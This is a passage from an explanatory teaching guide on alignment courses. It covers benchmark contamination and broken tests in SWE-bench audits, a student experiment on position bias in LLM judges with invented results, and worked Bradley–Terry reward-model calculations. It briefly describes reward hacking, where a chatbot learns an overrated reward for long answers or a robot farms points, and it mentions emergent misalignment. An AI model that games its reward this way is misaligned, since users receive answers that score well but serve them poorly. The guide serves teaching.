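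This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but little evidence of how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered, or what the models would have scored otherwise. GPT-5 also had the official solutions while it questioned the models, so its questions could have revealed parts of them. OpenAI used another model to check for such leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. A teacher should also mention that OpenAI sells models that people compare on these benchmarks, although here it published evidence against its own model too.

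The contamination finding fits Section 3.3.2, but none of the seven subsections deals with faulty tests, where the answer key is wrong. These tests also add a third reason for failure to those in Section 2.2.3, because a model can do what people asked and still fail a problem when the test is wrong.

OpenAI had advised other developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit. In eight months, the best models had gone from solving 23.3% of the benchmark's 731 public problems to 80.3%. An automated filter flagged 286 problems, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken problems (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

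Students can use these figures to work out how a model could succeed on broken problems. A score of 80.3% means that a model solved about 587 problems. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the model's successes were on broken problems. This is partly because some broken problems have weak tests that an incomplete solution can pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing detail. Faults in a benchmark can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and OpenAI's total does not show which effect is larger.

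### Turning a research question into a three-week project

Anwar and colleagues intend each research question to be about the size of a dissertation, so students need to narrow one considerably. Not every question is suitable. Nine of the 13 in Section 3.3 begin with "can we" or "how can", and most of those require a new method. A student who spends three weeks looking for an automatic way to find the best prompt and fails hasn't shown that none exists. Questions about whether an effect exists are better, because a negative result can answer them.

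Question 91 asks how an evaluation of one LLM by another may be biased or misleading, and how to make such evaluations robust. A student can reduce it in four steps:

1. Choose one bias. Position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, is easy to isolate because the student can swap two answers and change nothing else.
2. Choose one judge and one kind of material, such as a single version of a chatbot that compares answers to everyday science questions. A different model should write the answers, so that the judge can't favour its own.
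3. Leave out the second half of the question, about how to fix the bias.
4. Make a prediction with a number in it. For example, the judge will choose the answer it reads first in at least 60% of its judgements.

The student collects 100 pairs of answers and has the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, in a new conversation each time. The judge must choose one answer. The two answers should be close in quality, since even a biased judge will probably choose a much better answer in both positions. Length can't explain the result, because the longer answer in each pair appears once in each position.

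Here are invented results for two judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which it chose the same answer both times | 66 | 66 |
| Pairs in which it chose the first answer both times | 27 | 18 |
| Pairs in which it chose the second answer both times | 7 | 16 |
| Share of all 200 judgements that went to the first answer | 60% | 51% |

In the last row, each pair on which the judge was consistent counts as one vote for first position, and each pair on which it always chose the first answer counts as two. For Judge A this gives (66 + 2 × 27) / 200 = 60%.

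Each judge changed its verdict on 34 pairs when the order of the answers changed, so neither is very reliable. Only Judge A clearly favours the first answer. Judge B favoured the first and second answers about equally often, as it might if it were guessing on the close pairs. A student who counted only the changed verdicts would report the same position bias for both.

The student also has to decide beforehand which results would count against the prediction. With 34 changed verdicts, chance typically moves the final percentage by about 3 points. A result of 54% or less is at least twice that far below the predicted 60%, so it counts against the prediction. A result of 60% or more supports it, and anything in between is inconclusive. Judge B's 51% would count against it, which would be worth reporting because the studies behind Section 3.3.4 are from 2023 and newer judges may have less of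 this bias.

In the first week, the student chooses the judge, writes down the prediction and tries out the prompt on ten extra pairs that won't count. In the second week, she collects the 200 judgements. She should also repeat 20 of them without swapping the answers, because if the judge changes its verdict on these, something other than answer order is making it inconsistent. In the third week, she analyses the results and writes a short report, which should say that the result applies only to one judge and one kind of question.

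Students who speak another language could do the same with question 95, about blind spots in evaluation. They could put 100 questions to a model in both languages and predict that its accuracy will be at least ten points lower in their other language. A gap close to zero would count against the prediction. They would have to check the translations carefully, or they might measure their own translation mistakes.

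### An excerpt for undergraduates and one for graduates

Undergraduates should read only the parts of Section 3.3 that build on things they already know, followed by the easier half of the first audit:

- the paragraph on terminology (Section 1.2)
- the opening of Section 3.3 and the first paragraph of 3.3.1
- Sections 3.3.2, 3.3.3 and 3.3.6
- the summary just before the research questions
- the parts of OpenAI's February audit on how SWE-bench works and on faulty tests, without the code

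This is about 2,000 words, or half an hour at 65 words a minute. Students should have the table of terms beside them and can skip the citations. In class, they could read the description of the `get_annotation` problem and the one line of test code that requires that function, then explain why a correct solution would fail. They could then rewrite either the description or the test to make the problem fair. They don't need to know Python for this exercise.

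Graduate students with some ML can follow the reader's guide more closely:

- the whole introduction (Section 1)
- the opening of Section 3 and its summary table
- Section 2.2.3, on the limits of benchmarks
- all of Section 3.3, including the research questions
- both of OpenAI's audits

That is around 8,000 words, which takes about an hour to read at 130 words a minute and two hours at 65. Before class, each student should choose one of the 13 research questions and write half a page on how to narrow it, including a measurement and a result that would prove their prediction wrong. The teacher should return any plan that could succeed regardless of the data.

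## One topic taught from a survey and from a textbook

The lessons in the last three sections all needed examples that the teacher had to write. A textbook should save some of that work, and comparing a survey with a textbook on one topic is the easiest way to see how much. A good topic is how a reward model learns from human comparisons, because the mathematics fits on a page and students can check it with a calculator. The 2023 survey covers it in Sections 2.1 to 2.3.

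### The textbooks

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) offers "a gentle introduction to the core methods" for people with some quantitative background. Nathan Lambert built an RLHF team shortly after the release of ChatGPT and has since trained several open models. His book is available in print and online as the RLHF Book. In the web version, he calls it a textbook in one place and "not a comprehensive textbook" in another, where he describes it as a quick book for reminders and getting started. It counts as a textbook here because it addresses learners, explains most ideas before using them and comes with experiments to run. Readers need entry-level experience with language models, reinforcement learning and ML, so a student who missed the first two questions of the diagnostic quiz isn't ready for it.

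Two other textbooks cover the whole field. Dan Hendrycks wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) for readers from any discipline, and much of it is about safety engineering, ethics and the difficulty of getting people to cooperate. Its most useful idea on this topic is a distinction between three kinds of preference: what people's choices reveal, what they state when asked, and what they would want if better informed. A judge who picks one of two chatbot answers is stating a preference, which may not match the other two kinds. The *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, covers RLHF in its chapter on specification, the problem of telling a system what people want.

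Either of these would help a class understand why developers learn a reward from people at all. For the mathematics, Lambert's book is the better one to compare with the survey because it has a chapter on reward models. He has also recorded lectures to go with it.

| | 2023 survey, Sections 2.1 to 2.3 | RLHF Book and its lectures |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Defines the logistic function. Uses "policy" in Section 2.2 and explains it in 2.3. Uses "maximum likelihood" without explanation | Introduces state, action, reward and policy with a thermostat, two chapters before the one on reward models |
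| Formulas | States them | Derives them line by line |
| Examples with numbers | A choice between a certain gain and a gamble | Ratings of 5 and 2 for a pair of answers |
| Exercises | None | Experiments with code at the end of five chapters |
| Limits of the method | Noisy judgements, lost information about how much better an answer is, reward hacking | Preferences that change or depend on context, a bias towards long answers, training too hard on an imperfect reward |
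| References | Dozens within a few pages | Standard references for particular claims |
| Latest version | Shorter journal article, November 2025 | Print edition, July 2026, with later corrections on the web |

The print edition also includes learning aims for students. As Manning, the publisher, presents it, the *Reward Modeling* chapter opens with three: how language models learn to predict human preferences, how developers build reward models, and which kinds they use today. A teacher who uses the survey also has to write learning aims.

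### From comparisons to rewards

It is easier to say which of two essays is better than to give each a mark out of 100, and the same is true of a chatbot's answers. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down precisely what people want from a model, so developers use recorded preferences as a substitute.

In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives the example of someone asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that molecules in the air scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths. Answer B refers vaguely to light and the atmosphere and concludes that it's basically physics. A judge picks Answer A. The reward model has to use many choices like this to assign each answer a number.

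The Bradley–Terry model, in its original 1952 form, assigns every item a positive strength. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins 3/4 of the time.

Strengths must be positive, but a neural network can output negative numbers. Researchers therefore have the network output a reward and calculate the strength by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of that reward, which always gives a positive number. For example, the model might give answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.2.

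1. The strengths are e^1.2 = 3.320 and e^0.2 = 1.221.
2. The chance that a judge prefers A is 3.320 / (3.320 + 1.221) = 0.731.
3. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by e^1.2 gives 1 / (1 + e^−(1.2 − 0.2)) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731.

The last line is the familiar form of the model, the *logistic function* of the difference *d* between the two rewards. Both texts write it as σ(*d*).

Training also needs a loss, which measures how far the prediction was from the judge's choice. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the chance the model gave to that choice. If the judge prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If she prefers B, which the model gave a chance of 0.269, the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.313. A model that gave A a 99% chance would have a loss of only 0.010 if she chose A but 4.605 if she chose B, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss.

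Students can see how training uses this by pretending that training adjusts the two rewards directly. The loss changes with A's reward at a rate equal to the chance the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. If the judge prefers A, that chance is 0.269. With a step size of 1, A's reward rises to 1.469 and B's falls to −0.069, which raises the predicted chance of A from 0.731 to 0.823. If the judge prefers B, the same rule moves both rewards in the other direction by 0.731, a larger change because the model had considered this outcome less likely. A's reward falls to 0.469, B's rises to 0.931, and the predicted chance of A falls to 0.387.

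Training a real reward model changes the weights of a network rather than individual rewards, so one comparison also shifts the rewards of other answers that resemble A or B. This lets the model score answers that nobody has judged. The model can also learn to reward something the judges never meant to favour, such as length, if the answers they preferred happened to be long.

### Adding a constant to both rewards

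If we add 5 to both rewards, they become 6.2 and 5.2. The difference is still 1, so the chance is still 0.731 and the loss is unchanged. Adding 5 multiplies both strengths by e^5, or about 148, which cancels out of the fraction.

Students tend to accept this and then forget it when they see an actual reward. Because the comparisons don't determine the constant, a reward of zero has no special meaning, and a developer can't assume that every answer with a positive reward is good enough to show to users. Rewards for different questions are also hard to compare. Judges choose between answers to the same question, so a poem with a reward of 3 isn't necessarily better than a proof with a reward of 1.

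Multiplying the rewards does change the prediction. Rewards of 2.4 and 0.4 differ by 2, which raises the predicted chance of A to 0.881. The scale of the rewards therefore reflects how predictable the judges are.

A class that has worked through the robot vacuum cleaner may ask whether the constant could matter once a system trains on the rewards. For a chatbot that gets one reward per answer, the constant makes no difference, because every answer gains the same amount. But a robot that collected an extra 5 points every second could earn more by never finishing the job.

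To check understanding, a teacher can ask for the loss when a model gives two answers rewards of 0.4 and −0.6 and the judge picks the answer with −0.6. Students who understand that the loss depends only on the difference between the rewards won't need a calculator. The difference is again 1, so the loss is 1.313.

### When judges disagree

With a single comparison, a reward model could always lower its loss by moving the rewards further apart. Disagreement between people prevents this, for example when 100 people compare A and B and only 60 prefer A.

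| A's reward minus B's | Predicted chance of A | Loss for each judge who picks A | Loss for each judge who picks B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.713 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.927 |

The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance matches the share of judges who chose A. A difference of 1, which looked reasonable before, now gives a higher average loss than a difference of 0. Students who saw the rain table in the calibration lesson will recognise this as overconfidence.

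If all 100 judges choose A, there is no best difference, because a larger difference always lowers the loss. Developers have to stop training at some point, and Lambert notes that they typically go through the comparisons only once to avoid fitting them too closely.

Close calls are also more useful as data than easy ones. According to Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the information in a comparison depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that A wins. This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.05 when *p* is 0.95, so a developer with a limited budget learns about five times as much from a close comparison as from an easy one.

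The method still loses information, however many people compare answers, because they can record only which outcome is better, not by how much. In the survey's example, option A always gives a benefit of 1, while option B gives 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the other 60%. People who compare the outcomes prefer A 60% of the time, so a reward model gives A the higher reward, by 0.405, as the table above shows. But B's average benefit is 4, four times that of A.

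Meta's Llama 2 team collected ratings as well as choices and added a margin to the loss. In Lambert's example, the preferred answer is rated 5 and the other is rated 2, so the formula subtracts a margin of 3 from the difference in rewards. With our rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, the result is 1 − 3 = −2. This raises the loss from 0.313 to 2.127, so training pushes the two rewards much further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it was helping less and less.

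Preferences may also have no consistent order. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists this among the ways real preferences violate the assumptions behind a single reward, along with changes of mind during labelling and sensitivity to the framing of the question. Students can now prove the earlier claim that single scores can't represent circular preferences. Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. A 70% chance requires a difference in rewards of 0.847, so the three differences would have to add up to 2.54. But (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*) + (*c* − *a*) is always zero, so no set of rewards fits. The model's best fit is to score all three the same and predict 50% each time.

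### From the reward model to the chatbot

RLHF usually has three stages, because developers train a language model on good examples of answers before they collect any comparisons. In the last stage, when the chatbot learns from the reward model, they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. In the survey's formula, the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

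The formula is easier to understand if the chatbot has only two possible answers and starts out giving each half of the time. Without the penalty, it would learn to always give A, because A has the higher reward. With the penalty, the best strategy is to give A with probability σ(*d*/β).

| Strength of the penalty (β) | How often the chatbot gives answer A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% |
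| 0.1 | 99.995% |

With a weak penalty, a small difference in reward is enough to make the chatbot give the higher-reward answer nearly every time. This is fine if the reward model is right about A. But if the reward model has learned to overrate long answers, users will nearly always get long answers, which is reward hacking. The penalty can limit this effect, but it doesn't correct the reward model.

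### What each text supplies

| Step | 2023 survey | RLHF Book and its lectures | What the teacher adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people compare answers instead of scoring them | Explained | Explained | The essay-marking comparison |
| From strengths to rewards | Missing | Explained | The values 3.320 and 1.221 |
| From the fraction to the logistic function | Result only | Every line | The calculation of 0.731 |
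| The loss | Formula only | Derived, with code | The values 0.313 and 1.313 |
| Adding a constant | Missing | Stated in one sentence | What it means for reading a reward |
| Disagreement and lost information | The gamble, with numbers | A list of assumptions that fail | The table for 60 judges against 40 |
| Training the chatbot | Three stages and a formula | Three stages without jargon, then full chapters | The example with two answers |

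A teacher using the textbook mostly adds numbers, while one using the survey also has to fill in several missing steps that a beginner can't be expected to supply alone.

A written-out derivation can still contain errors, and in *Q&A 2* Lambert describes one that a reader found in the book's derivation of the loss. The derivation began by maximising the chance of each judge's choice and only then took the logarithm, which works for one comparison but not for the average over many. Suppose one model gives the judges' actual choices in two comparisons chances of 0.99 and 0.10, and another gives both 0.50. The first has a higher average chance (0.545 against 0.500) but a much worse average loss (1.156 against 0.693). The loss ranks the models correctly, because the chance of getting both choices right is 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099 for the first model and 0.25 for the second.

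Lambert has corrected the mistake in the book and the slides. A class using an older download should look for it, which would make a good exercise for stronger students.

The survey also has errors on these pages. It appears to swap the definitions of "object preference" and "label preference", and it misspells both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce, a related model for ranking more than two answers. The spelling "Palckett-Luce" may make the second model harder for students to look up. None of these errors affects the formula, and the simplest solution is to leave the paragraph on categories out of the excerpt.

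### What the survey does better

The survey is much better than the textbook at showing what else developers could have done. In about two pages, its RLHF section describes several methods that each change only one part of the process, and a teacher can put four of them in one table. The textbook covers these methods in separate chapters.

| Method | Who compares the answers | Separate reward model | How the chatbot learns |
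|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | Yes | Reinforcement learning on the rewards |
| Rejection sampling | People | Yes | Imitates the highest-scoring of several answers |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | People | No | Trains directly on the comparisons |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | A language model that follows written criteria | Yes | Reinforcement learning on the rewards |

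The table shows that developers can drop either the separate reward model or the human choices used to train it. A student who has learned only the Bradley–Terry lesson could easily think that RLHF always needs both. The survey cites a summarisation study in which people rated models trained with AI feedback about as highly as models trained with human feedback.

The survey also describes disputes more openly than the textbook. It reports that a lot of comparison data may be needed, then cites research that succeeded with less. After describing DPO, it cites work that questions whether a reward for each answer can replace comparisons between pairs, and warns of overfitting. It also raises the question of how to balance helpful answers against harmless ones, and mentions findings that later training on benign data can weaken a model's safety training.

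Lambert's opinions in the book will help a beginner, because the survey rarely identifies which of its many methods mattered, but a student could mistake those opinions for settled facts. For example, The RLHF Book calls the *superficial alignment hypothesis* wrong. This is the claim that a model learns almost all its knowledge in its first round of training, so that later training mostly teaches it a format for answers. The book argues that models can learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and then score better on a range of reasoning tests. That is good evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis but weaker evidence about RLHF, because the training in question rewards correct answers instead of answers people prefer. Lambert has also spent years building the methods whose importance is in dispute, so he knows them unusually well and may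 be somewhat attached to them.

In its chapter on the history of RLHF, the RLHF Book recommends "a proper survey paper" to readers who want a more exhaustive list of the original research. It also encourages them to read several papers on each topic, because results in this area are often noisy and hard to reproduce.

### Which text dates faster

The dates of the two texts don't support one possible reason for choosing a survey, which is that a textbook becomes outdated faster in this field.

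| Date | 2023 survey | Lambert's book |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First preprint | |
| January to March 2024 | Versions 3 and 4 | |
| August 2024 | | Early draft |
| April 2025 | | Later draft |
| November 2025 | Shorter version in a journal | |
| July 2026 | | Print edition, with corrections continuing on the web |

The textbook is at least eight months more recent than the survey. One pair of texts isn't enough to generalize about textbooks, and Lambert's is unusual in having a web version that readers help to correct. A printed textbook that waits years for a second edition would be less current. The format and the author's willingness to keep revising the text probably matter more than whether it is a survey or a textbook.

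Frequent revision causes a small problem for reading lists because chapter numbers change. The chapter on direct alignment methods such as DPO came second in the online draft of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics* (Lambert, 2024). It is now chapter 8, so a reading list should give the chapter's title as well as the version.

The Bradley–Terry formula, the part of the topic that students spend most time on, is more than 70 years old and still holds, but it now explains less of a chatbot's training than it used to. The survey presents RLHF as the main way to align language models. In the RLHF Book, RLHF is one of three kinds of training that follow the first round. The newest kind, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, needs no reward model of human preferences because a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics or coding problem is right. A class that reads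 only the survey would learn the formula correctly but overestimate its role in training.

### From a survey passage to a lesson

A teacher who wants the survey's range can still turn one of its passages into a lesson in five steps. The survey's short passage on rejection sampling serves as an example. It explains that the developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and trains the chatbot on the highest-scoring answer.

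1. List the prerequisites. Students need to know what a prompt is, that a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, and what a reward model does. If they have done the lesson above, nothing is missing. It helps to write the aim of the lesson as something students will do, as a reading group did in *Week 3 — Feb 26*. One of its aims is to derive the Bradley–Terry objective and explain why it depends on differences in score. Here, the aim could be to explain why sampling more answers can make the chosen one worse.

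2. Choose one original paper. The survey cites two for this method, one by Dong and colleagues and one by Touvron and colleagues. The paper by Touvron and colleagues is a long report on the whole Llama 2 family of models, and rejection sampling is a small part of it. Dong and colleagues' paper is about the method, so it is the better choice. Students should read the description of the method and one experiment, and be able to say what the researchers compared.

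3. Add an example with numbers. Suppose a reward model scores four answers 0.2, 1.2, −0.5 and 0.9. The developer keeps the one with 1.2. Now suppose that one answer in 100 is bad but fools the reward model into giving it the top score. With four answers, the chance that at least one of them does this is 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9%. With 16 it is 14.9%, and with 100 it is 63.4%. Sampling more answers gives the developer more good ones to choose from, but also more chances to pick one that only looks good.

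4. Set an exercise. Students could work out how many answers the developer can sample before the risk passes 10%. (The answer is ten, with a risk of 9.6%.) The next question should have a different structure. For instance, a company uses a program to pick the best of its job applicants, and students explain why advertising more widely might lead it to hire someone worse. For the Bradley–Terry lesson itself, Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* would work well. It trains a very simple reward model on artificial preferences that value correctness and safety more than length. Students can predict which features will end up with the largest weights and then watch the loss fall.

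5. Check the claims against current work. A recent textbook is a quick place to start. The RLHF Book still has a chapter on rejection sampling, and Lambert teaches it as a natural step before full RLHF, so the method is worth an hour of class time. The survey presents it as a response to the difficulty of scaling up RLHF, however, and that needs a note. Developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, which suggests that the difficulty was less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2023. The note should carry a date, since next year's teacher will have to check it again.

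## What alignment courses have assigned and how students responded

The six reading lists compared here rarely include any of the three papers. The only course that requires one comes from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, is the first author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

### Six reading lists

This is a convenience sample of courses whose reading lists are easy to find online, and most are American. It doesn't include any from Peking University, where the 2023 survey was written and where instructors are probably more likely to assign it. The count therefore shows what some instructors do, but it is weak evidence of how common surveys are in alignment courses generally.

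Four of the six lists come from university courses on AI safety or alignment. Boaz Barak teaches Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* is mostly about how AI systems learn from people. Princeton has had two courses, Elad Hazan's *AI Safety & Alignment* in about 2023 and Peter Henderson's *COS 598A* (2025). The other two lists are the Center for AI Safety's eight-week syllabus and *Alignment and Safety*, a resource page on a machine learning course's website.

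| Course | Date | The three papers | First assigned reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | After 2022 | *Unsolved Problems* required, whole | *Unsolved Problems* and a deep learning review |
| *Alignment and Safety* | 2024 or later | *AI Alignment* and *Unsolved Problems* optional, whole | No weekly order |
| Harvard | Autumn 2025 | None in the lists for weeks 1, 2, 6 and 8 | Two essays and a research paper on the future of AI |
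| Princeton, Henderson | Spring 2025 | None among the papers suggested for weeks 2 to 10 | None in week 1 |
| Princeton, Hazan | About 2023 | None among the listed titles | No weekly order |
| University of Utah | Autumn 2023 | None | Textbook chapters on reinforcement learning |

One course requires one of the papers, another offers two as resources, and four list none. These counts exclude *Foundational Challenges*.

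Timing partly explains this. Hazan's course and the Utah course ran in about 2023, before *Foundational Challenges* existed, and the 2023 survey came out at the end of October that year. Only the Harvard course and Henderson's Princeton course could have used all three papers. But *Unsolved Problems* had been available since 2021, and none of the four university lists includes it.

These instructors do use other kinds of overviews. The last reading in the University of Utah course was an overview of catastrophic AI risks, assigned the week before Thanksgiving. Hazan's list has *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* at the top, along with two books for general readers. In Henderson's course, students could choose an open-problem paper on RLHF in the week about reward specification, and one on interpretability two weeks later. An open-problem paper on one topic is easier to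 fit into a course than one on the whole field, because the lectures can cover the background it requires just before students read it. The philosophy course in *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* similarly assigns *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in week 14.

Barak explained some of his reasons before his course began, in *Call for suggestions*, a post asking readers of an online forum what he should teach. He intended 80% of the course to be technical and to cover research papers, and he wanted to include recent results he would not otherwise find time to study. He said other people's course materials had never worked for him, and that several of his earlier courses had led him to write his own textbook. Commenters recommended dozens of readings, but none of the three papers.

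An alignment researcher who wants to choose and sort the literature for his course himself has little use for a survey. A teacher who has one week for alignment and doesn't do research in the field has much more use for one. The absence of surveys from specialist courses is therefore weak evidence against using one in a general ML course.

### What students read first

Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students in the Harvard course, described its first week. One reading was an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor arguing that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, as electricity did. Another was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and become superhuman within about five years. The third was a paper that measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. In class, students discussed whether it makes sense to talk about an AI system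 "wanting" something, and why *AI 2027* contained so many specific details.

The Utah course began with the mathematics instead. Students first read a chapter on Markov decision processes (models of choices made in sequence) from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook and sections of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, then moved on to research papers. This order makes sense because nearly every later paper requires knowledge of reinforcement learning. The course also shows that an instructor can use a textbook for the prerequisites without having one for alignment.

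Student programmes also tend to start with background. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by the MIT student group MAIA, begins with a self-paced introduction to neural networks, and the programme run by the Brown University group BAIST (2024) begins with a session introducing machine learning. At UC San Diego, the first week of *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) covers the foundations of generative AI.

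Of these courses, only the Center for AI Safety's opens with an overview of the research field. The others open with technical background or, at Harvard, with a debate about where AI is heading. Starting without an overview may make sense, because categories such as assurance and governance are hard to remember before a student has seen examples of them. But no one tested the order, and the instructors may simply have started where they usually do.

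The student programmes also strictly limit reading time. MAIA assigns no work outside its weekly meetings. BAIST participants spend about an hour reading and an hour in discussion, all in the same session. At 130 words a minute, a participant can read all of *Unsolved Problems* or about ten pages of *AI Alignment* in an hour.

### The Harvard evaluation

Of the 65 students in the Harvard course, 44 responded to the university's evaluation (Harvard, 2025), and 34 of those rated the course materials. Their mean rating was 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for the department. Twenty-one students chose "excellent", seven "very good", five "good" and one "fair".

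The students who gave those ratings had read research papers and essays, not surveys. Before the second lecture, they read five papers on how developers train language models. The rating question also covered websites and audio-visual materials. Most of the written comments on materials mention Perusall, the website where students read the texts and commented on them together.

The 0.28-point gap between the course's rating for materials and the department's is also fairly uncertain. With 34 ratings and a standard deviation of 0.86, the standard error of the mean is about 0.15, so the gap is a little under two standard errors. The course as a whole scored 4.43, which is 0.44 above the department, and goodwill towards Barak and his guest speakers may have raised the rating for materials. But students rated the feedback on their work 3.59, slightly below the department's mean.

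Another 31 students did not rate the materials. Their mean rating would have had to be 3.82 to bring the whole class down to the department's 4.13. That is possible if less enthusiastic students were less likely to fill in the form, although the same problem affects the department's figure.

One student wrote, "I'd strongly suggest excerpting papers", explaining that people start skimming early when they have 150 or more pages to read. The student didn't say what period those pages covered, but the five papers assigned before the second lecture could easily have totaled that many. At 600 words a page, 150 pages would take 11.5 hours to read at 130 words a minute and 6 hours at 250. The 32 students who reported their hours spent an average of 5.5 hours a week on all work outside class, including projects, so if the 150 pages were for one class, most students had to skim.

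Another student found the readings informative and "not too overwhelming" for someone just getting started in AI safety. That student probably already knew some machine learning, since Harvard expects students to have the equivalent of an undergraduate ML course, to be comfortable with proofs and to be able to train a basic neural network. The comment is therefore weak evidence of how an undergraduate without that background would cope. Even within the class, students disagreed about what the course required. One thought that truly understanding the readings took strong programming skills and mathematical ability, while another said the course used no real maths.

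The class was also highly selected. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. The staff chose them by interest, background and their work on a first assignment. The assignment was to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in other areas too. Everyone admitted had therefore already worked through a research paper. Two of the three students who described the first week were also already interested in the subject. One helped run a student group on AI safety, and the other had read a book about alignment.

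Rinberg also says that the staff only lightly enforced the reading and should have enforced it a bit more, so some students may have rated papers they had only skimmed. He reports 35 responses to the official evaluation, which matches the number of students who rated the course overall. The 44 in the evaluation report is the number who responded at all.

In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, written a few weeks into the semester, Barak says that students' comments on Perusall showed him what they found confusing, and that many students left substantive comments. A teacher who assigns an excerpt from a survey could also use students' comments to find missing explanations, such as where the coin was in the CoinRun example. A small class could use a shared document instead of Perusall.

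### ML Safety Scholars

The other substantial evidence comes from ML Safety Scholars, a summer programme that the Center for AI Safety ran in 2022, mostly for undergraduates. Over ten weeks, it taught machine learning, then deep learning, then ML safety. More than 450 people applied, and the organisers admitted just over 100. According to Woodside, the project manager, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out.

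Partway through, at Hendrycks' suggestion, the organisers began assigning published papers. Students started with ML papers and moved on to safety papers. For each one, they wrote a summary and gave a non-trivial strength and a non-trivial weakness. Woodside reports that students overwhelmingly liked this, and that many felt more confident about reading papers afterwards. One said of the summaries, "I felt like I was roleplaying as a researcher."

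The reading task probably contributed to the students' positive response. A student who has to find a weakness must work out what a paper claims and whether the evidence supports it. But every student had the same task, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the papers. Liking the task also doesn't show how much students learned. On learning, Woodside makes only the modest claim that exam results and written responses suggested students had "some grasp" of the safety material.

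Students also spent only about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three, because the deep learning part was so difficult. In future, Woodside would drop the general machine learning part and give deep learning more time. A single alignment week in an ML course can easily shrink in the same way if students are still struggling with neural networks when it begins, which is another reason to give the diagnostic quiz early.

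#### What the survey of graduates leaves out

Every graduate responded to the programme's anonymous survey because they had to confirm they had completed it before receiving their final stipend. The survey did not include anyone who dropped out, and Woodside notes that this could bias the results.

Forty-four of the 63 graduates, or 70%, said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem. Depending on how the 41 dropouts would have answered, the share among all 104 students could be anywhere from 42% (44/104) to 82% (85/104). The popularity of the paper readings is uncertain for the same reason, because students who hated writing summaries may have dropped out.

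Woodside asked students who dropped out for feedback and found it fairly similar to the feedback overall, though many of them wanted less work. Many students had also assumed that the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration, so the dropouts may have left because of the hours rather than the papers. Even so, a text that works for people who can spend 30 hours a week on a course may not work for someone who has only three hours a week.

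The completion rate doesn't show how many unpaid students would finish the same work, because students could earn a stipend of $4,500 over nine weeks. Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the money. The stipend let people attend who could not otherwise afford to, which may have made the group more typical of students in general. It also gave students a reason to finish readings they might otherwise have abandoned.

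The organisers suspected 19 students of plagiarising assignments, about 18% of those who started. Woodside thinks the stipends probably contributed, and found that students who struggled more plagiarised more. So handing in a summary doesn't prove that a student read the paper. This was in the summer before ChatGPT came out, and summaries are much easier to get now.

### Reading tasks worth borrowing

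UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026) has no textbook and lets students use generative AI for everything except short in-class quizzes, which test basic knowledge of the readings and homework. The quizzes count for 20% of the grade, and critiques of the readings count for another 20%. Students hand in each critique the night before class and may skip three without a penalty. A critique covers the paper's main contribution, how it differs from earlier work, one strength and one weakness, a question for class, and an idea for follow-up research.

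Princeton uses debates in which one student presents a paper, two defend it and two criticise it. The critics must say specifically what is missing. The rest of the class scores the paper before and after the debate, so students can see whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

Most of these tasks suit a paper that reports one piece of research, which may be one more reason why courses that rely on critiques and debates don't assign surveys. The tasks need only small changes to work with surveys, though. No course here has tried the suggestions in the last column of this table.

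| Task | Where | Change for a survey or open-problem paper |
|---|---|---|
| Written critique | UMass Amherst | Instead of saying how the paper differs from earlier work, students check one claim against the source that the paper cites for it. |
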